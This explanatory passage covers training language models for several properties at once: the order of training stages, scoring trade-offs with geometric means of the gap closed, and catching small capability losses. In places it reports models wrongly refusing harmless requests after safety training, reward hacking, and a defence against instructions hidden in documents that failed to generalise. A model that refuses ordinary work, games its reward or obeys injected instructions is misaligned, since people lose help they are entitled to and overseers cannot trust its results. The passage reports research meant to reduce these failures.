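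The order can also prevent a side effect. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied why teaching a model to refuse harmful requests also makes it refuse harmless ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Training on one prompt changes the answer to another roughly in proportion to how similar the model's gradients are on the two. If the similarity is 0.6, a step that raises the chance of refusing a harmful request by 10 points raises it by about 6 points for the harmless one. This similarity stayed high throughout ordinary safety training.

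They therefore added a stage before safety training. It pushes apart the model's internal representations of harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. Standard safety training follows, with 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. They report fewer wrongful refusals, with safety preserved and little loss of general ability. XSTest, one of their five tests of wrongful refusal, also supplied the 250 harmless prompts for the new stage, so the other four tests are better evidence.

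For some properties, the order of the training steps follows from how the method works. Temperature scaling should come after any training that changes the model's confidence. DP-SGD has to cover every stage that uses the private records, because a single stage of ordinary training on those records removes the privacy guarantee. Later stages that use only other data leave the guarantee intact.

### Choosing weights without an agreed ranking

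People may agree that a model should be fair, private and honest but disagree on how much each matters. Weighting the losses equally doesn't settle this, because each loss's influence also depends on its scale. A loss that ranges from 0 to 10 will usually dominate one that ranges from 0 to 1.

Chen and colleagues put different tests on one scale by measuring the share of the gap that a method closes:

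c = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

These shares are then combined using their geometric mean, which favours balanced improvement. Suppose one method closes 50% of the gap on one property and 2% on another, while a second closes 20% on both. The ordinary averages are 26% and 20%, but the geometric means are 10% and 20%, so the second method ranks higher.

This score still reflects a value judgement, because it treats closing half of the privacy gap as equal to closing half of the fairness gap, which many people would dispute. It also falls to zero if a single property fails to improve. For the joint runs, Chen and colleagues therefore took the geometric mean over only the properties that improved and multiplied it by the share of properties that improved. That version treats a property that got much worse the same as one that didn't change, so it needs a separate rule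 against losses.

People can often agree on minimum standards more easily than on how to weight the objectives. Those who dispute how to trade privacy against fairness may still accept that a new model should be no worse than the old one on either. A developer can set these minimums as constraints and then improve whichever property has the most room for improvement. If several models meet the minimums, the developer can follow Si and colleagues' advice to report the whole range of achievable combinations, instead of a single best score, so that the people affected can choose. Since the ranking of language models changed with the weights in earlier comparisons, the developer should also check whether the preferred model stays near the top under other reasonable weights.

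### Measuring every property after each change

When Chen and colleagues' agents worked on one failure at a time, the best methods passed a check for lost capability. Yet the instruction-following score fell in all ten runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the method that reduced reward hacking also lowered a mathematics score by 10 points. The methods still passed because the check used only 200 or 300 questions per test and rejected a method only if the confidence intervals for the scores before and after training didn't overlap. As a result, it caught only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

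The width of such an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a drop of about 1 point by the same rule would take more than 100 times as many questions. Small losses can also add up. If a developer makes ten changes that each lower the score by 3 points and compares each model only with the one before, every change passes and the total loss is 30 points. The developer should therefore also compare each new model with the original.

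Each property also needs several tests, because when agents tuned a method on a single test, its gains didn't carry over to others. One such method, meant to stop a model from obeying instructions hidden in documents, closed 71% of the gap on its own test but only 2% on a second, and it made the model less safe on a third, widening the gap by 12%. Anthropic cautions that the accepted methods may have damaged unmeasured capabilities, and that the researchers did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.
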